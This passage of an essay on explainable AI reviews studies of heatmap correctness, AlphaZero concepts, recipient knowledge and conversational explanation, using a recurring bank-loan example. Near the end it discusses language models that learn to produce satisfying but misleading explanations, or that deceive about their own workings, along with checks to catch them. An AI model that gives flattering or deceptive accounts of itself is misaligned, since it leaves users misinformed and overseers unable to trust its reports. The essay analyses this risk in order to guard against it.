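Other researchers had compared existing explanation methods to see whether people did better with those that scored higher on computed measures of faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between these scores and how well people and AI classified images together. Colin and colleagues came closer to measuring understanding, because their participants had to predict the system's outputs. They found no clear link either, and for some sets of images participants predicted less accurately with the more faithful explanations. But the methods also differed in appearance and complexity, so faithfulness may not explain any of these results.

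Baer and colleagues therefore varied only the correctness of the explanations. Participants saw a wavy line of 200 points and predicted whether an AI would put it in Class A or Class B. The line contained a 30-point feature, a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. The rest was random and had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the feature was hard to find by eye. A heatmap highlighted the part of the line that the AI's decision supposedly depended on, but participants still had to work out for themselves that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

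Baer and colleagues generated the lines and the classifications themselves, without an actual AI, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would be. They made the other explanations less correct by shifting the highlighted region sideways until it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the feature. At 70 per cent, the highlight was nine points off. They added some random noise to all the heatmaps, including the "fully correct" ones, to make them look like the output of real methods.

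The 200 participants lived in Britain or the United States and had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw explanations at one level of correctness. They made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and only the second 20 counted towards the result. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

| Share of the feature highlighted | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
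|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Participants did significantly worse when explanations were 70 or 55 per cent correct than when they were fully correct, by 14.6 and 16.5 percentage points respectively. They did 6.6 points worse at 85 per cent, but this result was inconclusive because the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Going from 70 to 55 per cent made little further difference, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more.

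They take this to mean that understanding collapses once correctness falls below some threshold between 100 and 70 per cent. A simpler explanation for the lack of a further drop is that participants were already close to guessing at 70 per cent, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. It is more surprising that participants did so badly when the highlight still covered most of the feature. A highlight shifted to one side may have shown them a slope instead of the peak they needed to see, and some did describe trends when asked what the AI was using.

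Scores varied widely around the averages. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others did little better than chance. At 70 and 55 per cent accuracy, nobody got more than 15 right. So the main effect of the less accurate explanations was to reduce the number of people who worked out the rule.

Even among the 23 participants who did well with fully correct explanations, only 12 described the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one and two reported none. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without grasping the rule, or they may have grasped it but struggled to put an abstract shape into words. Across all the groups, another 23 people described only the heatmap and not the line underneath, for instance by saying that the AI "focused on the hot areas".

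Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to whether an explanation was correct. When the explanations were fully correct, 59 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among those given explanations that were 55 per cent correct, 37 per cent still agreed, although hardly anyone in that group could describe the pattern. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43). With less correct explanations, the correlations were mostly close to zero.

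The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the shifted heatmaps were useless or drew people away from the feature. It also tested only one simple rule, one type of data and one kind of error, and real methods may make other kinds.

The errors in these heatmaps also weren't idealizations. Shifting a highlight doesn't simplify the explanation, and it misleads people about where to look, which is the one thing the heatmap was meant to show them. Potochnik and Fleisher can accept every result, because they defend falsehoods that remove distracting detail. To test their view, researchers would have to compare an accurate but complicated explanation with a simplified one that is wrong only about things the participants don't need.

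## What the recipient knows, needs and can take in

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, some people who saw fully correct heatmaps predicted well, while others did little better than guessing. So equally accurate explanations can work for one person and fail for another. A recipient may lack a concept that the explanation relies on, be unable to keep the whole explanation in mind at once, or have wanted to know something else.

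### Chess concepts that grandmasters lacked

Ada knows what a debt is, so the clerk can use the word. But an AI system may rely on concepts that no human has. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read from the network of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then searched the same program for concepts that humans didn't have.

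They represented a concept as a list of weights *v*, one for each unit in a layer of the network. AlphaZero plans by searching through possible continuations, so they compared the line of play it chose with lines it considered and rejected. If $z_t^+$ stands for the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ for those after *t* moves of a rejected line, then *v* must satisfy

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \;\geq\; v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t$$

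This means the concept is at least as strongly present at every step of the chosen line as in the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues looked for a list that met this condition and had small weights, most of them zero, to exclude irrelevant units.

Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidate concepts survived two stages of filtering by Schut and colleagues. They first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished program in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder, because patterns from human games could account for these concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

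Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each worked on three or four of them, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles alone, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
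|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference was the position of Black's pawn, which now left Black's king less sheltered. AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same trade would have left it in a losing position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

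All four improved, but the study is too small to show much more than that such teaching is possible. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems too small. Those rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if we calculate it across the 13 concepts in the usual way.

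The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think players this strong are less susceptible to it. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle the question. They ran no such comparison with people, but they did with the early version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions.

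The grandmasters learned from examples, without a verbal explanation. Schut and colleagues do try to describe the concept behind the bishop's detour, which they say seems to involve exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. This description is so broad that it would fit much good chess, and they warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts.

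### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for what they find in neural networks. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they share words such as "fork" and "pin". Useful words also have a suitable level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be used, while a word as general as "thing" conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues want the new words to give more detail than a description of a network's outputs but less than a full account of its mechanism.

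Hewitt and colleagues also think familiar words encourage people to see human concepts where there are none. In 2017, OpenAI described a single unit that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name to remind people that it probably differs from the human concept of sentiment.

The bank's small network has the same problem. A researcher labelled one of its units "light debts", but the unit is active whenever income − 3 × debt + years is above zero. For the man who owes 50,000 and has spent twelve years in his job, that comes to 4 − 15 + 12 = 1, so the unit is active for the most indebted applicant. With a made-up label such as "brask", readers would at least have had to ask what it meant.

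One objection is that a longer description in ordinary words would do just as well as a new word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may always exist, but reply that it would be awkward to reuse and combine, whereas a short word such as "house" can go into "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good reply for engineers who discuss the unit every day, but it is less relevant to Ada, who needs the concept once and would have to hear the long description anyway to learn the word.

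Hewitt and colleagues concede that someone can refer to a concept without understanding it. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's condition that a new concept should be one the learner can understand with help but not yet alone. Schut and colleagues chose world champions for the same reason.

A model that has learned a new word might be able to explain it. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) taught new words to Gemma, a small Google model, by training only the numbers that represent each word. One of the words stood for single-sentence answers. When asked for synonyms of it, Gemma gave several, including "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. The same request cut the median answer of a different model, Gemini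 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms. "Lack" worked fairly well on the language model Gemma in place of a new word it had been trained on, but would baffle anyone who asked what the new word meant. On average across seven concepts, the trained words produced 92 per cent of the intended change in Gemma's answers, Gemma's longer descriptions of those words produced 83 per cent, and the first synonym it gave produced only 25 per cent. This test measures how a description affects a model, so researchers would still have to try the descriptions out on people.

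### How much a person can keep in mind

Someone who knows every concept in an explanation may still be unable to keep all of it in mind. Working memory holds information while a person is using it. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan put its limit at about four chunks, where a chunk is anything the person treats as a single unit. To check her refusal in her head, Ada has to remember three figures from her file, two weights, the threshold and a running total. The shortened rule, 9 − 3 × debt, is much easier to work with.

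What counts as one chunk depends on what a person already knows. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The master then put about 16 pieces back correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others. The exact numbers mean little with only three players, but the results suggest that the master's advantage came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, not from a larger memory.

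Spelling out everything a beginner needs can make an expert do worse, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. In *Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design* (1998), Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller studied trainees who were learning to read diagrams of electrical circuits. Beginners needed explanatory text inside the diagram. As the same trainees gained experience, the text helped them less, and much more experienced trainees did better with the diagram alone. The usual explanation is that experts still have to read the text and relate it to what they know, which takes up working memory without teaching them anything.

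An expert could skip the text, but that is difficult when it is part of the diagram. A bank could put the extra steps on a second page, where Ada would find them and a statistician could ignore them. These experiments used teaching materials, though, and there is less evidence about explanations of AI systems. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, cite other researchers' claim that an explanation's complexity must match what the user can handle, but note that those researchers did not analyse it.

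### What people want to know

A single scale from beginner to expert is also too crude for the bank, because the clerk knows about lending but not about neural networks, while the engineer may know little about lending. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* proposes that designers of explanations first ask who the recipient is, then what needs explaining and how to deliver the explanation, in that order. To answer the first question, it rates each group's two kinds of knowledge separately and adds the group's aim.

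| Recipient | Knowledge of the field | Technical knowledge | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Low | High | Analyse, debug and improve the model |
| Operators, such as bankers and doctors | High | Low | Use its outputs in their decisions |
| Validators, such as auditors | Medium | Medium | Check fairness, reliability and compliance |
| Subjects, such as customers and patients | Low | Low | Understand, contest or come to trust decisions about them |

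The "what" of an explanation includes whether to explain one output or the model's general behaviour, and whether to describe the effects of the inputs or the internal mechanism. The "how" includes the wording and whether to use a short written summary or a confidence score. For example, a doctor and a patient may need different explanations of a system that detects early signs of a disease. The doctor might also want to know how often the system raises false alarms.

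The framework is a useful checklist, but its default answers are less convincing. Of its six kinds of method, it recommends only counterfactual explanations for subjects. These would tell them what change to their file would have changed the result. That suits Ada if she wants a loan next year, but if she suspects that the bank treats people from her neighbourhood unfairly, she needs the kind of evidence that the table reserves for validators. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* warns that explanations can create inequalities of knowledge, and always giving subjects the simplest explanation is one way to create them.

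Hoffman and colleagues found that people's needs depended less on their group than on the work they were doing. They interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, all but two of whom had experience in more than one role. Some needed to explain a system to somebody else. Interviewees needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and they wanted access to engineers they trusted. Only about half said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had.

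These were senior people with postgraduate degrees, so they can't tell us what Ada would ask. In *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed 24 people from a job agency and an apartment complex where mostly retirees lived. Each heard about one of two systems. The first predicted job-seekers' chances of finding work from facts such as age, education and nationality. The Austrian employment service had piloted it but never fully introduced it. The second was a wristband for elderly people that would detect falls and record how they slept, moved and ate.

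Participants could question the researcher for half an hour before they had to vote on whether the system should be adopted. For the second 15 minutes, they also had a list of questions that AI developers and designers had helped to compile. Schmude and colleagues sorted the participants' questions into four categories: the data, the system's context, its use and its technical specifications. When participants thought the risks were high, they were especially interested in why someone had introduced the system and what it was for.

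An explanation that lists only the inputs behind a decision may not answer the recipient's question. If a bank uses a formula to score Ada, she may want to know why it uses a formula at all, and learning how much each input contributed to her score wouldn't tell her.

Participants' confidence in their decisions tended to rise after the explanations, but some felt that their understanding was incomplete and couldn't say why. People who can't tell what they're missing can't ask about it, so a bank that only answers customers' questions will miss some of what they need. Schmude and colleagues relied on participants' ratings of their own understanding, which can't show how much anyone learned.

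### Three robots, two audiences

People with different training may also read different things into the same explanation. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, showed videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots made identical moves but explained them differently. One gave reasons, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its actions ("I will stand still"). The third displayed unlabeled numbers estimating how good each available action was, so viewers couldn't tell what the numbers measured or which action each belonged to.

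The viewers were 96 students on a university AI course and 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education. Everyone ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and intelligent they seemed.

On every quality, the AI students preferred the robot that gave reasons. They found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its actions, but they ranked it as more intelligent and had about as much confidence in it as in the other. The other group had less confidence in the robot with the numbers than in the one that announced its actions, but showed no clear preference among the three robots when ranking intelligence.

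Written comments suggest why the numbers did so well. According to *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same study, some people without AI training couldn't understand the numbers and took this as a sign that the robot must be intelligent. Lahaye's lecture slides, *Explainable AI* (2024), quote an AI student who also didn't understand the robot's method but could see that it used "mathematical calculations". Another student valued the numbers because they might be useful if something went wrong.

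So the students' training didn't stop them from trusting numbers that nobody could have interpreted, and may have made them more likely to. The study measured impressions, so it doesn't show whether either group understood the robots' decisions. But it suggests the bank shouldn't assume its own engineers will notice when a technical explanation contains nothing useful.

### When an explanation fits too well

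An explanation can also fit the recipient's false beliefs. Suppose Ada believes that banks care only about how long people have held their jobs. The clerk could truthfully tell her that two more years in her job would have got her the loan. This explanation is short, uses only concepts she has, and tells her one way to get what she wants. But it strengthens her false belief, and she may wait two years when she could have paid off enough debt to qualify in six months.

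The danger is greater because people fill in what an explanation leaves out. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people make sense of an AI system as they do of other people, by projecting their own beliefs onto it. A mathematical model based on this idea predicted participants' responses better than the alternatives tested. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites evidence that gender and education affect which explanations people prefer. Choosing explanations by preference could increase the danger, though, because people may well prefer an explanation that doesn't correct their mistakes.

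A comparison to something familiar can be easy to understand and still be a poor explanation. In a 1983 BBC interview, the interviewer asked the physicist Richard Feynman why magnets repel each other. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) uses the interview to show that a good answer depends on what the questioner already knows. Feynman also refused to say that magnets attract as if rubber bands connected them. The interviewer would have understood the comparison, but it would have been a cheat, because rubber bands pull back together through electrical forces, which are closely related to the magnetic forces Feynman was being asked to explain.

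The best reply to the objection is that an explainer who knows about a false belief can choose an explanation that corrects it. If the clerk knows what Ada thinks about jobs, he can point out that Ben and Carla had also been in their jobs for only one year and got their loans. That explanation fits Ada better than a general account of the formula because it uses cases that contradict her theory. Buçinca and colleagues' contrasts with a predicted mistake worked similarly.

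A defender of tailoring can add that the clerk can tailor an explanation to Ada without agreeing with what she believes. Nyrup and Robinson judge an explanation by whether it lets people draw the inferences their purposes require, and Ada can't plan well if she thinks her debt is irrelevant. To check that she understands this, the clerk could ask her whether an applicant with her income, ten years in the job and debts of 60,000 would get a loan (8 − 18 + 10 = 0). If she says yes, she still thinks debt doesn't matter.

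These replies assume that the explainer can find out what the recipient believes, which is easier in a conversation than in a letter. Correcting people may also be harder than confirming what they expect. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) describes a study in which people who had expected an output were well served by explanations of the facts behind it, but neither these nor counterfactual explanations seemed to suit people who had expected something else. The explainer also has to want to correct the mistake. If Ada owes her 20,000 to the same bank, the bank earns interest on it for as long as she believes her debt doesn't matter.

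## Explaining as an exchange between two parties

The clerk can correct Ada's mistakes only if he notices them, and people who know something tend to overestimate how much of it they convey. In *The Rocky Road from Actions to Intentions*, Newton (1990) asked some people to tap out well-known songs with a finger and others to name them. According to *Music Monday Can You Name That Tune* (2019), a blog post about the experiment, the tappers tapped 120 songs from a list of 25 and expected listeners to recognise half of them, but the listeners recognised three, or 2.5 per cent.

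With only three successes, the true rate could easily be twice as high, but that would still be far below 50 per cent. The usual explanation is that tappers can't help hearing the melody in their heads, so they don't notice how little the taps convey. Tapping is an extreme case because it carries rhythm but no pitch, whereas the clerk can use words. But he has the whole formula in mind when he says "It was your debt", and Ada hears only those four words.

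Economists call this the curse of knowledge, and financial incentives don't eliminate it. Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021) describes an experiment in which students who knew an outcome from 1980 earned rewards for estimating what other students, who didn't know it, had predicted. Market forces cut the bias by about half. Experience with customers may not eliminate it either, since another study found that car sellers overestimate how much buyers know about cars.

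### What the other person doesn't know

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in a conversation normally assume that the other side is cooperating. He described cooperation with four maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

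In 1990 the psychologist Denis Hilton applied these maxims to causal explanation. Like Achinstein, he treated explaining as something one person does for another. He distinguished finding the causes of an event from choosing which of them to mention. An event usually has many causes, and a cooperative explainer mentions the one the other person doesn't already know.

Suppose Ada knows what she owes but has never seen the bank's formula. She learns nothing from "You owe 20,000", but she does learn something from "Every 10,000 of debt loses you three points". A colleague of the clerk's knows the formula but hasn't seen Ada's file, so "She owes 20,000" is the better answer for him. Hempel's full derivation of the refusal contains both statements, while Hilton's rule selects the premise that each listener is missing.

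In a 1993 study, Ben Slugoski and colleagues gave participants information about the personality and circumstances of a young man who had committed a crime, and asked them to explain the crime to someone else. Participants who thought the other person already knew about his personality tended to mention his circumstances, while those who thought the person knew about his circumstances tended to mention his personality.

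The maxims also affect what people infer from omissions. If the clerk mentions only the debt, Ada may reasonably assume that her short time in the job made no difference, because a cooperative clerk would have mentioned it. She would be wrong, since two more years in the job would have got her the loan.

Hilton's rule is hard to follow because the clerk has to know what Ada knows. Newton's tappers were bad at this kind of judgment.

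### Finding out along the way

Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues, who draw on linguistics, psychology and studies of child development, think an explainer has to find this out during the conversation. They see three faults in earlier research on explainable AI:

- It treated the recipient as passive, as if a complete and accurate description of a system would produce understanding by itself.
- It reduced the social side of explaining to personalisation. Designers adjusted an explanation to traits such as expertise or personality, although what a person understands keeps changing while they listen.
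- It assumed that the gap in the person's knowledge was fixed and that the explainer could identify it in advance, so it paid too little attention to the different kinds of understanding people might need.

In an example from Rohlfing and colleagues, an algorithm recommends an unusual training course to someone looking for work. The person may want reasons so they can challenge the recommendation, or may want help with the next step. After learning more about the profession, they may have a question that they couldn't have asked at the start. The researchers therefore call the explanandum, the thing to be explained, a "moving target".

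Their account of the conversation uses three quantities that can change from moment to moment. In a slightly simplified notation, $C_t$ is what Ada understands at time *t*, $M_t$ is the clerk's estimate of it, and $G_t$ is what he wants her to understand. He can't observe $C_t$, so he has to work with the difference between his goal and his estimate:

$$\Delta(G_t, M_t)$$

A conversation at the bank might go like this:

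1. The clerk tells Ada that her debt cost her the loan.
2. Ada asks whether paying off 5,000 would be enough. It wouldn't, because her score would only rise to 8 − 4.5 + 1 = 4.5.
3. From her question, the clerk learns that she knows debt matters but not how much. Rohlfing and colleagues call this monitoring.
4. He tells her that every 10,000 costs three points and that she is two points short, and lets her do the rest. She works out that she must pay off about 6,700. This is scaffolding, which means giving someone just enough help to manage the next step.
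5. Ada asks why a man who owes 50,000 got a loan. She now wants to know whether the rule is sensible, so the clerk has to change his goal.

The idea of scaffolding comes from research on how adults help children with tasks too hard for them. The adult gives more help to a less competent child and withdraws it as the child improves. In an explanation, the recipient can scaffold too. By asking about 5,000, Ada showed the clerk what to explain next. Rohlfing and colleagues say that the explainer and the recipient construct the explanation together, or "co-construct" it.

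The setting also matters. People learn routines for explaining. They establish a topic, settle what needs explaining, go through the connections, close the explanation and return to ordinary talk. These routines give each side a role. The clerk expects Ada to show at some point that she has understood, and she may feel pressure to do so even if she hasn't. Rohlfing and colleagues suggest that people may feel less of this pressure with a machine, and cite a study in which students asked a robot more questions than they asked a human teacher.

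Rohlfing and colleagues also cite an experiment by Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych (2004), in which one person told another how to build Lego models. Pairs who couldn't monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. But a misunderstanding of a loan decision is harder to see than a misplaced brick. Rohlfing and colleagues offer a framework but no experiment of their own, and they leave open which signals show that someone has understood.

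The choice of signal is a serious problem because people often don't know they have misunderstood. If the clerk relies on Ada's nods, his estimate $M_t$ will be only about as accurate as her rating of her own understanding. He would learn more by asking her to predict a decision.

Later studies suggest that conversation can help. Tong Zhang, Jessie Yang and Boyang Li (2025) gave 120 people explanations of an image classifier. Comprehension improved in the half who discussed the explanations with a human expert, while the half who read about them alone showed no such improvement. Dylan Slack and colleagues (2023) built TalkToModel, a system that lets people question a predictive model in ordinary language. In its evaluation, 73 per cent of the healthcare workers agreed they would use it over a point-and-click system, though this measures preference rather than understanding.

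### Reading too much into a chart

Even people who can ask for more information may not realise that they need it. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a small network that scored requests for a higher credit limit. It used six facts about each applicant, such as the number of past loans, and a score of 50 out of 100 meant approval. Three charts explained why one applicant had scored 31:

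- A contribution chart showed how much each fact had raised or lowered his score.
- A counterfactual chart showed the smallest changes that would have led to a different result.
- A what-if chart showed how his score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same.

The interviewees generally read each chart correctly. But when Xuan and colleagues asked a question that a chart couldn't answer, the interviewees rarely noticed, and answered from their own assumptions. Four of them thought the contribution chart also showed which way to change each fact. One reasoned that because three facts had counted against the applicant, their values must be too low and the applicant should raise them. By that reasoning, Ada should borrow more, because her debt took six points off her score.

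All nine tried to judge from the what-if curves which facts had mattered most, for example by picking the steepest curve. In the bank's formula, debt has the steepest line, at three points per 10,000, but income accounts for more of Ada's score (8 points, against 6 for debt).

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky". A chart leaves out how it was made, but readers need some of those details to know what they can infer from it. Grice's maxims suggest another reason for the mistakes. People may treat a chart like a cooperative speaker and assume that it includes whatever they need.

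Showing all three charts together didn't reliably correct the mistakes. Some interviewees settled on a favourite chart and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered each question with the right chart didn't reliably help either, because it never told people how they had misread the original chart.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that identifies what a person wants to know and checks whether the chart on the screen can show it. If the chart can't, the Navigator explains why and then provides one that can. For example, if someone looking at a what-if chart asks which fact mattered most, the Navigator explains that the chart varies one fact at a time and so can't rank them, and then shows a contribution chart. A language model, GPT-5.1, interprets the questions and words the replies, but ordinary code calculates the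 charts. In a check of 100 questions, the model picked a suitable tool 83 times.

In their main experiment, Xuan and colleagues analysed answers from 316 people recruited online. Each participant saw either contribution charts or what-if charts for two applicants. Some had only the chart and a short note about it. Others could also question a chatbot that explained the chart's limits but offered no other chart, and the rest used the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without a chatbot. The chart did not contain the answers to six of these questions, so the correct response to them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

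| Help before the test | Unanswerable questions recognised, contribution chart | Unanswerable questions recognised, what-if chart |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The Navigator also improved participants' answers to the other four questions, so they hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. The average score on those four questions rose from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent with contribution charts, and by 13.4 points with what-if charts. Participants who used the chatbot that only explained limits did about as well with contribution charts, averaging 79.2 per cent.

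Part of these large effects may come from the instructions. Xuan and colleagues told the chatbot groups that their goal was to identify what the chart could and couldn't show, and suggested questions about its limits. These groups also spent five or six minutes longer on the study. A fairer comparison group would have had the same goal and time with the chart alone.

The experiment also had no group whose chatbot supplied other charts without explaining the limits of the first one, so the evidence that extra charts alone aren't enough comes only from the nine interviews. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. For people who had only a contribution chart, the scores on the two kinds of question imply an overall score of 44 per cent, but Xuan and colleagues report 49. The discrepancy is small compared with the effects.

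Ratings of how easy the charts were to understand did not differ significantly between the groups. A bank that collected only these ratings would have had little reason to prefer the Navigator, even though people without it missed most of the unanswerable questions. With contribution charts, people who had learned only about the limits rated the chart as less detailed than people who had the chart alone. Both groups saw the same kind of chart, so those who had learned about the limits had probably become more aware of what it left out.

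The test measured whether people understood the charts, which is only a step towards understanding the network. Still, it shows how a system can monitor someone's understanding without asking them about it. If someone asks a question that can't be answered from the chart, they may have misread it.

### A language model that teaches

The Navigator responds to questions about a separate model. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model take the initiative and teach people about itself. Over a conversation of many turns, the model would offer clarifications and suggest topics without waiting for a question. It would also keep track of what the person knows and misunderstands and choose what to explain next accordingly, so that the person gradually forms a better picture of the model.

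The record of what the person knows can be implicit, as when a model remembers that someone has never heard of gravitational waves, or explicit, such as an organised map of what the person has and hasn't understood. Kim and colleagues argue that without a record, a model would have to guess what each person needs or explain everything at length.

They contrast this approach with "inspective" methods, which open up a model and examine it. One of their hypothetical scenarios extends the work that taught AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters through examples alone. In it, a chess program that could talk might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then design puzzles for that weakness and answer questions about them.

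Kim and colleagues report no experiments, and they expect such teaching to be hard to evaluate. The person's replies shape the explanation, so two people will rarely get the same one, and researchers can't easily repeat a conversation while changing only one thing. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people during development because this is faster and cheaper. But that could mislead developers, because a model may respond well to a machine-only synonym such as "lack" that would baffle a person.

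A model may also be unable to explain why it behaves as it does. Kim and colleagues compare it to a native speaker who forms sentences fluently but can't teach anyone the rules. They hope that a person and a model could discover the reasons together by examining the results of hypothetical inputs the person poses. This seems more promising than asking the model for its reasons, because each result shows what the model does, even if its own explanation would be wrong.

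### When the explainer aims to satisfy

An explainer who knows what Ada believes and what confuses her can also tell which explanation she is likely to accept. The framework of Rohlfing and colleagues shows two ways this could go wrong. The explainer may have the wrong goal, such as getting Ada to stop complaining. Or the explainer may have the right goal but judge progress by signs such as her thanks and the end of her questions. In the second case nobody intends to deceive her, but a language model trained on people's ratings could still learn to give explanations that produce these signs when the person hasn't understood.

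Kim and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that a model's picture of its user can influence its behaviour in subtle and undesirable ways. Their method depends on a cooperative model, and they concede that it may not suit a model that deceives people successfully. It might also miss important behaviour, because it trades some completeness for interaction. They think inspective methods may work better for high-stakes uses, such as checking a model for hidden goals. In June 2025 they wrote that most advanced language models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they saw this as a reason to learn from the models while they were still cooperative.

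*GFGE* treats the recipient's understanding as an empirical question, and Kim and colleagues propose several ways to test it. The most direct is to have people predict what the model will do in new cases. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells Ada that anyone who has been in their job for three years gets a loan. This is true of people with her income and debt, who score 8 − 6 + 3 = 5, so she would pass any quiz limited to such people. But if she were asked about someone with the same income, three years in the job and debts of 30,000, she would wrongly predict a loan, because that person's score of 8 − 9 + 3 = 2 is too low. Somebody other than the chatbot should therefore choose the questions and mark the answers against the bank's real decisions.

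Researchers can also check whether an explanation helps people do better at a task that matters to them. For example, they could look at whether a chess player's rating improves, or whether engineers find faults in a model faster. Neither result depends on how satisfied people are with the explanation. But a chess player might improve just by practising more, so researchers would need a comparison group.

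Predictions and tasks reveal a false account only if it leads to mistakes in the cases people try. To test what a model claims about its own workings, Kim and colleagues suggest questioning it while researchers change its internals, which they call "open-model surgery". The bank's small network, which adds income to the output of its "light debts" unit, shows how this could work. Ben's total is

$$4 + \max(0,\; 4 - 3 + 1) = 6$$

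and he gets the loan. If a chatbot claimed that Ben's income alone was enough, an engineer could set the unit to zero. His total would fall to 4 and the network would refuse him, so the claim would be false.

Kim and colleagues think a deceptive model would struggle to keep its story consistent with such evidence. They haven't tested this. In a large model, researchers also may not know which units to change or how to interpret the result. The check is most useful when the model makes a specific claim about parts that researchers have already identified.

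Other people also need something to examine, and a conversation leaves no chart or circuit diagram for them to look at. Kim and colleagues suggest asking the model to write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. But the model could repeat its mistakes in the summary or leave out whatever it got wrong. If Ada wanted to dispute the refusal, her lawyer would need the full transcript and the decisions and figures it refers to.
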